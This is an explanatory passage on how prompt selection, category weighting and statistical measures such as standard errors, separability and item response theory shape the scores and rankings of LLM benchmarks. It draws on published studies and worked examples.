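# Benchmark construction for LLM evaluation: how prompt selection shapes coverage and discrimination

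## How the choice of questions determines a benchmark score

A benchmark for large language models (LLMs) is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run their models on benchmarks to track progress and to advertise it. Companies consult published rankings, called leaderboards, when they decide which model to use. These rankings usually show a single percentage for each model. That percentage depends on both the model and the questions the benchmark's makers chose, and a different choice of questions can put a different model first.

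### What a benchmark consists of

The basic unit of a benchmark is the prompt, which is the text and any files the model receives. A question pairs a prompt with a reference answer, called the key. A program or a person marks the model's answer against the key. Where no short key would do, as with an essay or a business report, a person or a language model judges the answer instead. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching between answer and key, compared with 17.1% for language-model judges and 13.0% for human ratings. Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The model writes a short answer, a program checks whether it matches the key, and the percentage of matches is used as a measure of a more abstract ability, "multi-step mathematical reasoning".

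A model's rank on a benchmark can depend heavily on the marking rule. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, ran twelve models on 406 expert-written questions about Indian financial regulation and marked the same answers in more than one way. Under strict text matching, a model that wrote "19,000 crore" where the key had "Rs. 19,000 crore" got no credit for a correct amount. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under strict matching but tied for first when an answer counted as correct if either the strict rule or a language-model judge accepted it.

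Most evaluators report the proportion of answers that are correct. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most readers want to know generalized accuracy, which requires the chosen questions to resemble a fair sample of that universe, but benchmark builders often don't select them that way. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied exclusively on convenience sampling, using whatever datasets were readily available, and that another 27.0% used it for part of their questions.

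### The score as a weighted sum

Suppose that a benchmark's prompts fall into categories such as programming and law. Write w(c) for the share of prompts in category c, and p(c) for a model's success rate on the prompts in that category. The average over all prompts is then

S = Σ w(c) × p(c)

where the sum runs over every category and the shares add up to 1. The shares have nothing to do with the model. The makers of the benchmark set them, whether by design or by taking what was to hand.

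Take two invented models. Model A succeeds on 80% of programming prompts and 50% of law prompts, and model B on 70% and 65%.

| | Programming prompts | Law prompts | Score with 80% programming, 20% law | Score with 20% programming, 80% law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 74% | 56% |
| Model B | 70% | 65% | 69% | 66% |

On the first benchmark, A leads by five points (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74, against 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 65 = 69). On the second, with the same models, B leads by ten. A leads only when programming makes up more than 60% of the prompts. At exactly 60%, both score 68%.

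The gap between two models' scores is the sum of w(c) × [p_A(c) − p_B(c)] over all categories, where w(c) is the share of questions in category c and p_A(c) and p_B(c) are the models' scores in that category. If A is better in every category, changing the shares can change the size of its lead but cannot put B ahead. The ranking can reverse only if each model is better in some categories, and this happens most easily when the overall scores are close.

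The ranking of real models can change with the subject of the questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces *BenchHub*, a framework that pools 54 existing benchmarks and labels each question by subject and skill. Among the 15 open-weight models tested in English, 29.5% of pairs swapped places between science questions and questions on art and sports. The researchers also built 1,000-question tests in four ways: at random, in balanced proportions by subject, and in the proportions of each of two well-known evaluations. A typical model's average accuracy moved by 3.39 percentage points across the four mixes. A shift of that size need not change the order of the models if their scores move together, and the ranking can stay broadly similar. But the top model on a test set matched to the needs of an English legal chatbot was different from the top model on the balanced set.

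A larger body of evidence comes from LMArena (since renamed Arena), a website where users type any prompt they like, see answers from two models side by side and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard is based on votes rather than correct answers, but the mix of prompts affects it just as it affects an ordinary benchmark. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from the spring and summer of 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three of them reached the top five on data processing and analysis, a small category. The overall ranking would therefore have been a poor guide for a company choosing a model to clean up spreadsheets.

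Benchmark makers choose the questions within each category as well as the category's share of the prompts. In the formula, p(c) is the success rate on the questions *selected* for a category, which may differ from the success rate on the category as a whole. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators. These problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a model's success on them does not predict its success with larger numbers. Two benchmarks could therefore each devote 20% of their prompts to mathematics and still give quite different values of p(c) for the same model.

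### Coverage, difficulty and discrimination

Benchmark makers usually select prompts from a larger collection of candidates, called a prompt pool. To judge their selection, one needs to know the target distribution, which is the range of tasks that readers of the score want to draw conclusions about and how often each task occurs. For a hospital, that might be the questions its doctors ask a model in an ordinary month. Coverage is how much of the target distribution the prompts represent, and in what proportions.

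One common measure of coverage doesn't depend on the target. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses normalized entropy, which equals 1 when every category has the same share of the questions and 0 when one category has them all. Existing benchmarks score poorly on this measure. In machine learning, for instance, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, two well-known collections of hard questions, have few or no questions in several areas, which is a problem for users who need those areas tested. But an even spread of questions may not match the target. The two mixes in the table above have the same normalized entropy, 0.72, although they rank the models in opposite orders. An even split would score a perfect 1 and put B ahead by 67.5 to 65, even though B is the wrong choice for a user whose work is 80% programming.

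A question is difficult to the extent that models fail it, and a benchmark is difficult if even the best model gets many questions wrong. Difficulty therefore depends on both the question and the models tested, and the question writer's opinion is a weak predictor of it. Pall labelled questions as easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps, and the label predicted difficulty for only three of the twelve models. NIST found only a weak relationship between writers' labels and the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions. People and models may find different things hard, or the labels may be wrong even for people.

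Discrimination is how well a question, or a whole benchmark, separates stronger models from weaker ones. A rough measure for a single question multiplies the share of models that pass by the share that fail. The measure in *SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for generating questions on safety, security and privacy, behaves this way, peaking at 0.25 when half the models pass and falling to zero when all pass or all fail. It doesn't depend on which models pass, so a fuller measure must also reflect whether the stronger models are the ones passing.

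A harder question does not always discriminate better between models. If every model fails it, it is as useless for ranking them as a question that every model passes. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) found that discrimination tends to be lower at both extremes of difficulty, and that GPQA Diamond, with its concentration of very hard questions, was among the datasets with the lowest average discrimination.

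Improving a benchmark's discrimination can reduce its coverage. On Pall's benchmark, all twelve models got the same result on 148 of the 406 questions, or 36.5%, so those questions did not separate any of the models. All twelve must have passed most of them, since the best model missed only 42 questions in total. An expert wrote them to represent what regulatory documents contain, and a compliance officer may well need such answers every day. Deleting all 148 would leave the order of the models unchanged and widen the gap between the best and the worst from 14.5 points to 22.9. The shorter benchmark would be better for someone who only wants a ranking, but worse for someone who wants to know how often a model will get ordinary compliance questions right, because the deletion removes ordinary questions.

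Conversely, a question can discriminate very well between models but have almost no connection to anyone's work. A letter-counting puzzle that half of current models get right, for example, would have the highest possible value on the pass-times-fail measure. Jung and colleagues counted 205 slight variations on "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?" among the LMArena prompts, sent by users who were testing the models. The same data include more than 1,000 prompts that are only a greeting. Greetings are part of how people use chatbots, but the replies hardly differed, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of these cases. Those votes probably added little but noise to the ranking.

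A benchmark needs both coverage and discrimination to help a buyer choose between models. If it covers the target tasks well but is saturated, the best models all score near the top and the buyer can't tell which is better. A benchmark that separates models sharply on the wrong tasks produces a clear ranking, but not for the tasks the buyer cares about.

### What a score is evidence for

Testing specialists treat this problem as a question of validity, by which they mean whether evidence supports a particular reading of a score for a particular purpose. They don't call a test valid or invalid on its own. *Validity*, the opening chapter of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish jointly, calls the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect when no use is stated. Its example is a mathematics test that schools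 use to place pupils in courses. Evidence that the test does this well does not show that it can be used to evaluate teachers.

The same holds for the two invented models. Model A's lead of 74 to 69 on the programming-heavy benchmark is good evidence that it does better on that mix of prompts, but poor evidence that it would serve a law firm better. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would measure performance on that mix more precisely without improving the evidence about the law firm.

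The textbook chapter *Validity*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes the step from "430 of 500 questions" to "strong reasoning ability" as an inference that can fail even when the benchmark passes every internal check. If a coding benchmark's questions were copied from a popular tutorial site, and the leading models were the ones whose training data included that site, the scores would be stable and would separate the models, but they would measure memory of particular solutions.

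Poor coverage is one of the most common reasons a benchmark score fails to support a claim about a broader ability. The *Standards* call this construct underrepresentation, meaning that the test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure, so the score reflects something narrower than the test's name suggests. For example, a "coding ability" benchmark made up only of short Python functions omits debugging, system design and code review. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of benchmarks that sample a small part of an occupation but carry the name of the whole profession. Only 53.4% of the articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

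Benchmarks meant to support claims about professional work can use a long-standing method from employment testing. Test designers list the tasks that make up a job, ask experts to rate each task's importance and frequency, and draw the test from the highly rated tasks, at random or in set proportions. This requires an inventory of what people do at work. For the United States, the Department of Labor sponsors O\*NET, a public database that describes occupations by their tasks, skills and work activities, largely from surveys of workers. According to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*, it has data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements, grouped under 41 general work activities.

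Benchmark makers choose the content in several steps, whose order varies. They pick a source of prompts, such as examinations, chat logs or newly commissioned questions, which sets the initial mix of subjects. They run some models to see how well the questions separate them, and filter out prompts that are unclear or too easy. Some makers then keep only the questions that chosen models fail, which is called adversarial selection. The remaining questions need their answer keys checked, and the makers may shorten the set so that it costs less to run. Any step that drops prompts can change both the shares w(c) and the success rates p(c), often unintentionally, so the finished set can differ greatly from the original pool and even more from the work that people do. Makers can measure how far the benchmark differs from that work by comparing their questions with an inventory like O\*NET, or they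 can try to avoid the difference by building the benchmark from professional tasks.

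## Choosing the source of prompts and the mix of subjects

A benchmark maker should decide what the score is meant to represent before collecting any prompts. "The questions that tenants send to a housing charity in a year" is a better target than "legal ability" because it is specific enough for someone to check whether a set of prompts resembles it. Few makers do this. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the articles they reviewed defined what the benchmark measured, but almost half of those definitions concerned contested concepts. Only 17.1% of benchmarks drew any of their questions at random from a defined range of tasks.

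If nobody specifies a benchmark's target, the source of its prompts determines the target. In the same review, 43.3% of benchmarks used newly handwritten questions, 42.6% reused other benchmarks, 38.2% took questions from human exams and other existing material, and 31.2% used questions generated by a language model. Most combined several of these sources. Logs of real conversations with chatbots are another source.

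### Where prompts come from

Exam questions are the easiest to obtain because teachers and exam boards have already written them, sorted them by subject and supplied the answers. But they over-represent what one country's schools and professions teach, and they leave out most work that has no set answer. MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, has the first problem. According to *Global MMLU* (2024), 28% of MMLU's questions require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Among those questions, 86.5% of the culture labels were Western and 64.5% of the region labels were North American.

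Exams from another country differ in their mix of subjects as well as in culture. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that science and technology make up 76.1% of KMMLU, the Korean counterpart of MMLU, while more than half of MMLU is humanities and social science. A model that does worse on KMMLU than on MMLU may be weaker in Korean or just weaker in science.

Published questions can also end up in a model's training data. BenchHub tested the effect by training a small open model on 2,000 questions from the test portion of MATH, a set of competition problems. The model then scored 84% on MATH and ranked first of five models, but on a mix of nine mathematics benchmarks it scored 22% and ranked fourth.

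Commissioned questions give the maker more control over the subject and can stay private, but they cost more. For *QuALITY* (2021), a reading test based on long passages, the makers hired 22 freelance writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, and paid them an average of $21.05 an hour. Specialists charge more. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) reports paying contracted experts for each accepted question in LitQA2, a set of questions about the scientific literature, at rates that always came to at least $50 an hour.

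Expert-written sets over-represent whatever the writers know and whatever the benchmark's maker pays for. QuALITY's writers earned bonuses for hard questions, so they had a reason to avoid ordinary ones. Requiring an answer key also narrows the content. *LegalBench* (2023), which draws partly on datasets built by legal professionals, includes only legal reasoning questions with objectively correct answers. Its first tasks left out long documents because most models at the time could read only a few pages. It also tests the steps of legal reasoning separately, whereas a lawyer applies them in sequence to the same facts.

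Conversation logs come closest to what people ask chatbots. Users write the prompts for free, but the prompts come without answers, and many are too open-ended to have a single correct one. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares about 6,000 climate questions from three chatbot services with ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. The share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points larger in ClimaQA than in the logs. Users asked much more about climate policy and the energy transition, which ClimaQA barely covered.

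The kinds of question also differed. About 60% of the benchmark's questions asked for a fact, about 40 percentage points more than in the logs, where users more often wanted advice or help with writing. These differences remained when the researchers compared only questions on atmospheric science, so adding topics to the benchmark would not have removed them. As a partial remedy, they suggest drawing material from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, whose mix of topics is close to that of the questions people ask each other on Reddit. Benchmark makers could then write questions that have reference answers and cover roughly the right topics.

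Logs represent only the people who use a particular service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), which used 10,000 real conversations about coding and writing, warns that its sample is only in English and probably leans towards software developers. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied about 100,000 randomly sampled US conversations from 2024 with a more general product, Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot. Gathering and explaining information took up a much larger share of those conversations than of Americans' work. Logs also provide little information about tasks that people have never thought to give a chatbot, or have tried and abandoned.

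Model-generated questions are cheap and quick to produce in any subject, but they can favour the model that wrote them. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language pair, translate all the texts and grade the results. Each model ranked itself first on average. Bias here is the rank a model gave itself minus the average rank the other two gave it, so a negative number means self-preference. When a model both wrote and graded the test, the bias was −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT-4.1 and −0.55 for Claude. When an independent program did the grading, it shrank to −0.12, −0.24 and −0.09.

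Writing the questions therefore contributed some of the bias, though for Claude the grading contributed far more. These figures come from languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models kept reusing a few familiar phrases. The effect may be smaller in English. *Silencer* (2025) also found self-bias when models generated a benchmark's questions and labels, and traced it to several causes.

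### Measuring the mix

The simplest description of a benchmark's mix is a count of prompts per category. Dividing each count by the total gives the shares w(c). Normalized entropy then condenses the shares into one number:

normalized entropy = −Σ w(c) × log w(c) / log N

Here N is the number of categories in the taxonomy, including any that received no prompts. An empty category adds nothing to the sum, and the base of the logarithm makes no difference. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts in four categories, split 70, 10, 10 and 10. With natural logarithms, the sum is 0.25 for the large category plus 0.23 for each small one, or 0.94 in all. Dividing this by log 4 (1.39) gives 0.68.

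| Prompts in the four categories | Normalized entropy | Categories reached |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
| 34, 33, 33, 0 | 0.79 | 3 of 4 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.68 | 4 of 4 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.12 | 4 of 4 |

The second benchmark has higher entropy than the third even though it omits a whole category. The last column shows this omission in the share of the taxonomy's branches reached, but that share is perfect for the fourth benchmark, which has only one prompt in each of three categories. It is best to report both measures along with the counts.

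None of these measures shows whether the prompts within a category are varied. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) reports that SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, has 128 questions related to Colombia that cover only a narrow range of knowledge about the country. Another 234 questions, or 5.41% of the dataset, are about the rest of the Global South. More than a third of the dataset's apparent coverage of the Global South therefore comes from similar questions about one country.

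Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, converted prompts into numerical representations of their meaning and found clusters of similar prompts in every benchmark they checked, even within single MMLU subjects. If 50 prompts are near copies, a plain average counts the same piece of evidence 50 times. On four sets of security attacks, treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Weighting clusters equally, instead of prompts, shrank the gap between two small models on one of those sets from about ten points to two or less.

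The result also depends on who drew up the categories. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) replaces the subject list with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of recognizable concepts, and measures how strongly a benchmark's prompts activate each one. On Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), the best-covered concepts included step-by-step mathematical explanations, and the worst-covered included checking facts for consistency and refusing inappropriate requests. A subject taxonomy would probably have missed both gaps, since neither is a subject. But the concepts come from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and another model could yield a different list.

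### BenchHub: relabelling existing questions

A benchmark maker who finds a gap may be able to fill it with existing questions. BenchHub, the pool of 54 benchmarks from *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, holds 839,000 questions in ten languages, mainly English and Korean. Each question has six labels. Three of them, the task type, the answer format and the need for tools, come from the original dataset's description. A small language model labels each question by subject, skill and whether it is specific to one culture. The six broad subjects, such as science and technology, are divided into 64 finer ones.

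A benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents. According to the labels, 65.1% of the English questions fall outside their benchmark's stated subjects. ToolBench, for instance, tests whether models can use software tools, but some of its questions require knowledge of past basketball line-ups. Pooling benchmarks can also introduce duplicates, because benchmark makers copy from each other. The researchers found 285 pairs of practically identical questions across the English benchmarks, and a maker who does not remove the duplicates will count them twice.

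Changing the mix of subjects changed the order of the two strongest models tested in English. Qwen3-Next-80B led the smaller Qwen3-30B by 0.8 points on a random mix, 1.1 on a mix balanced by subject and 1.3 on the mix of MixEval, an existing general benchmark. On Chatbot Arena's mix, the larger model trailed by 1.7 points (72.7% against 74.4%). This is probably because the smaller model is much better at technology (84.7% against 75.1%) and Chatbot Arena has a far lower share of humanities and social science than MixEval (25.5% against more than half).

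A mix chosen for a particular use can have a larger effect. In Korean, Qwen3-Next-80B beat Qwen3-32B by more than three points on all four general mixes. The researchers then weighted the subjects for an imagined counselling service: psychology 0.5, Korean social interactions 0.3, and work, family and daily life 0.2. On that test the lead disappeared, and Qwen3-32B came first by 68.4% to 67.8%. This margin is small, and the weights were the researchers' own judgement.

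Wrong labels could have caused some of these shifts, since the labelling model matched existing subject labels only 87.1% of the time. To check, the researchers deliberately corrupted up to 30% of the subject labels. The models' rankings within each subject stayed close to the originals, with an average rank correlation of about 0.96, and at least 15% of model pairs still swapped places between the science ranking and the art and sports ranking.

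### FLAME: generating questions from a list of competencies

FLAME, the system described in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, first lists what a field contains and then generates questions to cover it. An expert chooses textbooks that cover the field. The textbooks' parts become broad areas and their chapters become competencies, and the expert spends a few hours merging overlaps. For each chapter, Gemini 3.1 Pro generates a chain of reasoning steps from the chapter's concepts, then writes a multiple-choice question whose solution follows those steps. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the steps and the answer, and faulty questions go back for repair. A final filter removes near-duplicates within each chapter.

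This produced 1,854 questions in machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance for $515 in model fees. Human checking costs much more. Experts spent 118 hours inspecting 290 of the questions, or about 24 minutes per question. At LitQA2's minimum rate of $50 an hour, that time would cost $5,900, and checking the whole set would cost about $37,000.

The makers compared their machine learning questions with those on AI and machine learning in MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, using twelve models.

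| Machine learning questions | Number | Normalized entropy | Error rate of the best model | Spread of model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21 | 0.68 | 76.2% | 5.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 85 | 0.81 | 20.0% | 6.7 points |
| FLAME | 970 | 0.98 | 28.3% | 10.8 points |

The last column is the average distance between a model's accuracy and the mean accuracy of all twelve models. The paper calls this "separability", a term that more often means the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. By this measure, FLAME's questions separate the models best, although those from Humanity's Last Exam are much harder. FLAME's entropy was 0.96 in one finance subject and above 0.99 in the other, while existing benchmarks ranged from 0.60 to 0.84 in the two subjects.

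The entropy comparison favours FLAME in two ways. First, FLAME's categories come from the same textbooks as its questions, and the system writes questions for every chapter, so a value near 1 mostly confirms that it worked as designed. Second, a benchmark with fewer questions than categories cannot reach 1. If each of the 53 machine learning chapters counted as a separate competency, 21 questions could score at most log 21 / log 53, or 0.77.

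FLAME also covers a broad range of topics but a narrow range of difficulty. It dropped the easy and medium questions because they barely distinguished between models in early trials. The two models that wrote and checked the questions were also among the twelve tested. A program marks the answers, which rules out bias in grading, but a smaller bias from writing the questions could remain.

Covering every chapter evenly suits a score meant to describe knowledge of a field as textbooks present it, but may not suit one meant to reflect what people ask. ClimaQA, which also came from textbooks, illustrates this limitation.

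### Choosing the weights

Once a benchmark has enough prompts in each category, its maker can weight the categories independently of how many prompts each contains. The invented model A scores 80% on programming and 50% on law, while B scores 70% and 65%. Suppose users send four programming requests for every law request. Suppose also that a programming request represents ten minutes of paid work and a law request an hour, at the same hourly wage. In 100 requests, programming then accounts for 800 minutes of work and law for 1,200.

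| Basis for the weights | Programming | Law | Model A | Model B | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per category | 50% | 50% | 65% | 67.5% | Average success across the listed fields |
| Frequency of use | 80% | 20% | 74% | 69% | Chance of success on the next request |
| Economic value | 40% | 60% | 62% | 67% | Share of the work, by wage cost, that the model gets right |

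Equal weights need no data about use, and they stop a large category from hiding failure in a small one. This suits a developer looking for weaknesses, or a public benchmark whose readers have many purposes. The score supports a claim about breadth, but only relative to the list of subjects used. If someone splits programming into "web" and "databases", and each model scores the same on both, programming gets two-thirds of the weight and A wins by 70% to 68.3%. BenchHub's taxonomy divides technology into 16 finer subjects and social intelligence into four, so technology counts four times as much if the fine subjects are weighted equally, but the same if the broad subjects are.

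Frequency weights are the natural choice for a company that already runs a chatbot and wants to know how often a new model will satisfy its users. The results apply to that population at that time, and use changes quickly. Tomlinson and colleagues found that the number of work activities making up 75% of what Copilot users wanted rose from 20 to 28 in nine months. Frequency also partly reflects what models can already do. Copilot tended to be able to help with a larger part of the work in the activities that people brought to it most often (a correlation of 0.64). A benchmark with these weights will therefore tend to overstate how capable current models are, and it will give almost no weight to rare requests where a mistake would be serious.

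Economic weights answer that last objection only if the rare requests involve a lot of paid work. They make sense for an employer or a government that wants to know how much work a model could take on. Rough figures exist for the United States. Tomlinson and colleagues combined official employment numbers with O\*NET's task ratings to estimate how often the workforce performs each activity, and wage data could turn that into a cost. But many of those activities are physical, and a benchmark maker would have to exclude those a chatbot can't do. Wages also leave out much of what people use chatbots for, such as a student's homework or a patient's question about a symptom.

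If a benchmark's makers publish a score for each category, readers can apply their own weights. This works only when every category has enough prompts. With 50 law prompts and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the law score is about seven points. If a law firm gives law 80% of the weight, the law prompts alone add a standard error of nearly six points to its overall score, even if the benchmark has thousands of prompts on other subjects.

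## Measuring how well the questions separate models

When one model scores four points higher than another, it may be the better model, or the benchmark may happen to contain questions that suit it. Statistical tools can estimate how likely chance alone is to produce such a gap. Benchmark makers can use the same tools to compare how reliably different sets of questions separate models, and to find which questions contribute most to the separation.

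### Standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. Another draw would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error (SE) is the typical size of that variation. For a score p on n independent questions, each marked right or wrong,

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

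Two more invented models, C and D, answer the same 500 questions. C gets 450 right (90%) and D gets 430 right (86%), so their standard errors are 1.3 and 1.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so C's interval runs from 87.4% to 92.6% and D's from 83.0% to 89.0%.

If C and D had answered different questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be

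SE of the gap = √(SE_C² + SE_D²)

or 2.05 points. The interval for the four-point gap would then run from just below zero to 8.0 points, which doesn't quite rule out that the models are equally good.

But C and D answered the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison. Suppose both models got the same 410 questions right and the same 30 wrong, only C got another 40 right, and only D got the last 20 right. If we score each question +1 when only C is right, −1 when only D is right and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.04, the same four-point gap. The variance of these scores is V = 60/500 − 0.04² = 0.118, and the standard error of the gap is √(V/n), or 1.54 points. The interval now runs from 1.0 to 7.0 points, so C is probably the better model.

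This method, called paired comparison, is more precise because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. If C's and D's results were independent, the two would disagree on about 106 questions instead of 60. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference between them. Readers can make a paired comparison only if the evaluator publishes results for each question, but most leaderboards show only totals.

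Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made paired comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores was about the same as that of a single model's score. Readers who have only total scores can use this as a rule of thumb to estimate the standard error of a gap.

Scores also vary because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Wang found that this randomness usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, so averaging several answers to each question helps. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, two typical models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single answers to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

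Some evaluators instead lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. The total variance is 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from the model's randomness and 1/12 from differences between questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so repeated attempts at a question are either all right or all wrong. The total variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, and averaging repeated answers can't reduce it.

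Repeating a test also doesn't account for the luck of which questions are in it. Wang criticizes the confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, because they are calculated from repeated runs alone. Such intervals describe only accuracy on those particular tasks, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, and are too narrow for a claim about similar tasks in general.

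Benchmark makers can use the same arithmetic to decide how many questions they need. To detect a true gap of size δ four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal, they need

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

With the V of C and D, detecting a four-point gap takes about 580 questions, a three-point gap about 1,030, and a one-point gap about 9,300. Miller uses a similar V of 1/9, which gives 969 questions for a three-point gap, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

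All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. When several questions share a passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recalculated the standard errors for three benchmarks to allow for such groups. The corrected standard error was 3.05 times the simple one for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage; 1.88 times for MGSM, which asks the same mathematics problems in several languages; and 1.10 times for RACE-H, another reading test. Other hidden sources of error also make standard errors too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

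### Separability, agreement and the Brier score

Standard errors apply to one score or one pair of models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes three measures that describe a whole benchmark. All three use bootstrapping, in which the evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates every model's score. After many draws, the spread of a model's scores gives its confidence interval.

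Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions graded by a language model, separated only 43 of the 190 pairs among twenty models, or 22.6%. Rank correlation alone would not have shown this, because the order of the models on MT-Bench still had an 89.9% correlation with their order on the voting site Chatbot Arena.

Separability is a conservative measure. C and D would not count as separated because their intervals overlap between 87.4% and 89.0%, even though the paired comparison distinguishes them. Separability also depends on which models are included, because adding a few very weak ones creates many easy pairs and raises it. Two benchmarks' separability can therefore be compared only on the same set of models.

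A benchmark can also separate two models with confidence but put them in the wrong order. Agreement with confidence measures how well a benchmark's rankings match a trusted reference ranking, for which Li and colleagues used Chatbot Arena. Each pair of models scores 1 if the benchmark and the reference both separate them and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them. The benchmark's agreement is the average score over all pairs.

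By this definition, agreement cannot exceed separability, but Li and colleagues report 26.6% agreement for MT-Bench and only 22.6% separability. They may have averaged only over the pairs that Chatbot Arena separates, which would give roughly the reported agreement.

The pair-rank Brier score also accounts for the confidence of a benchmark's predictions. For each pair of models, the probability P that the first is worse than the second is the share of bootstrap draws in which it scores lower. The outcome O is 1 if the reference ranking puts the first model lower and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is the average of (P − O)² over all pairs, and lower is better. A correct prediction adds 0.01 to the sum if made with 90% confidence and 0.16 if made with 60% confidence. A wrong prediction adds 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. A benchmark that gave every pair a probability of 50% would score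 0.25.

A benchmark with low separability can have a better Brier score than one that separates more pairs. AlpacaEval 2.0, another set of open-ended prompts, separated 83.2% of the pairs but had a worse Brier score than MT-Bench (0.11 against 0.09). AlpacaEval probably put some pairs in the wrong order with high confidence, an error that separability alone does not reveal.

A benchmark that reliably separates two models shows that they differ on its questions under its marking rule, but not which ability differs. Li and colleagues tested this on their own benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a language model compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. Llama-3.1-70B scored 44.5 with no special instructions, 53.5 when told to explain things in as much detail as possible, and 37.5 when told never to use markdown, which produces headings, bold text and lists.

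The confidence intervals for models in this range extend about three points either side, so the same model under two instructions would have counted as a clearly separated pair. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the detailed and plain versions scored almost the same (39.8 and 39.9). The unadjusted gap has some meaning, because some users do want more detail. But it reflects style, and a reader who saw only the scores could easily mistake it for a difference in reasoning or knowledge.

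### Item response theory

A benchmark's separability depends on its individual questions. The pass-times-fail measure of a question's discrimination ignores which models pass. Item response theory, which testing specialists developed for human examinations, takes this into account. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, apply its two-parameter version to language models. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

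P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. P is 50% when a model's ability equals b. The parameter a is the question's discrimination, which sets how steeply P rises with ability. Software estimates a and b for every question, and the ability of every model, from a table of which models answered which questions correctly.

For example, "What is a capital of Georgia?" could mean the American state or the country. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is clear but hard. Sung and colleagues point out that the two questions could have the same pass rate. Stronger models will tend to get the clear question right, so its a will be high. Success on the ambiguous one depends mostly on guessing which Georgia the question writer meant, so its a will be close to zero. Evaluators also use low values of a to find faulty questions.

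The amount that a question reveals about a model's ability is its information:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

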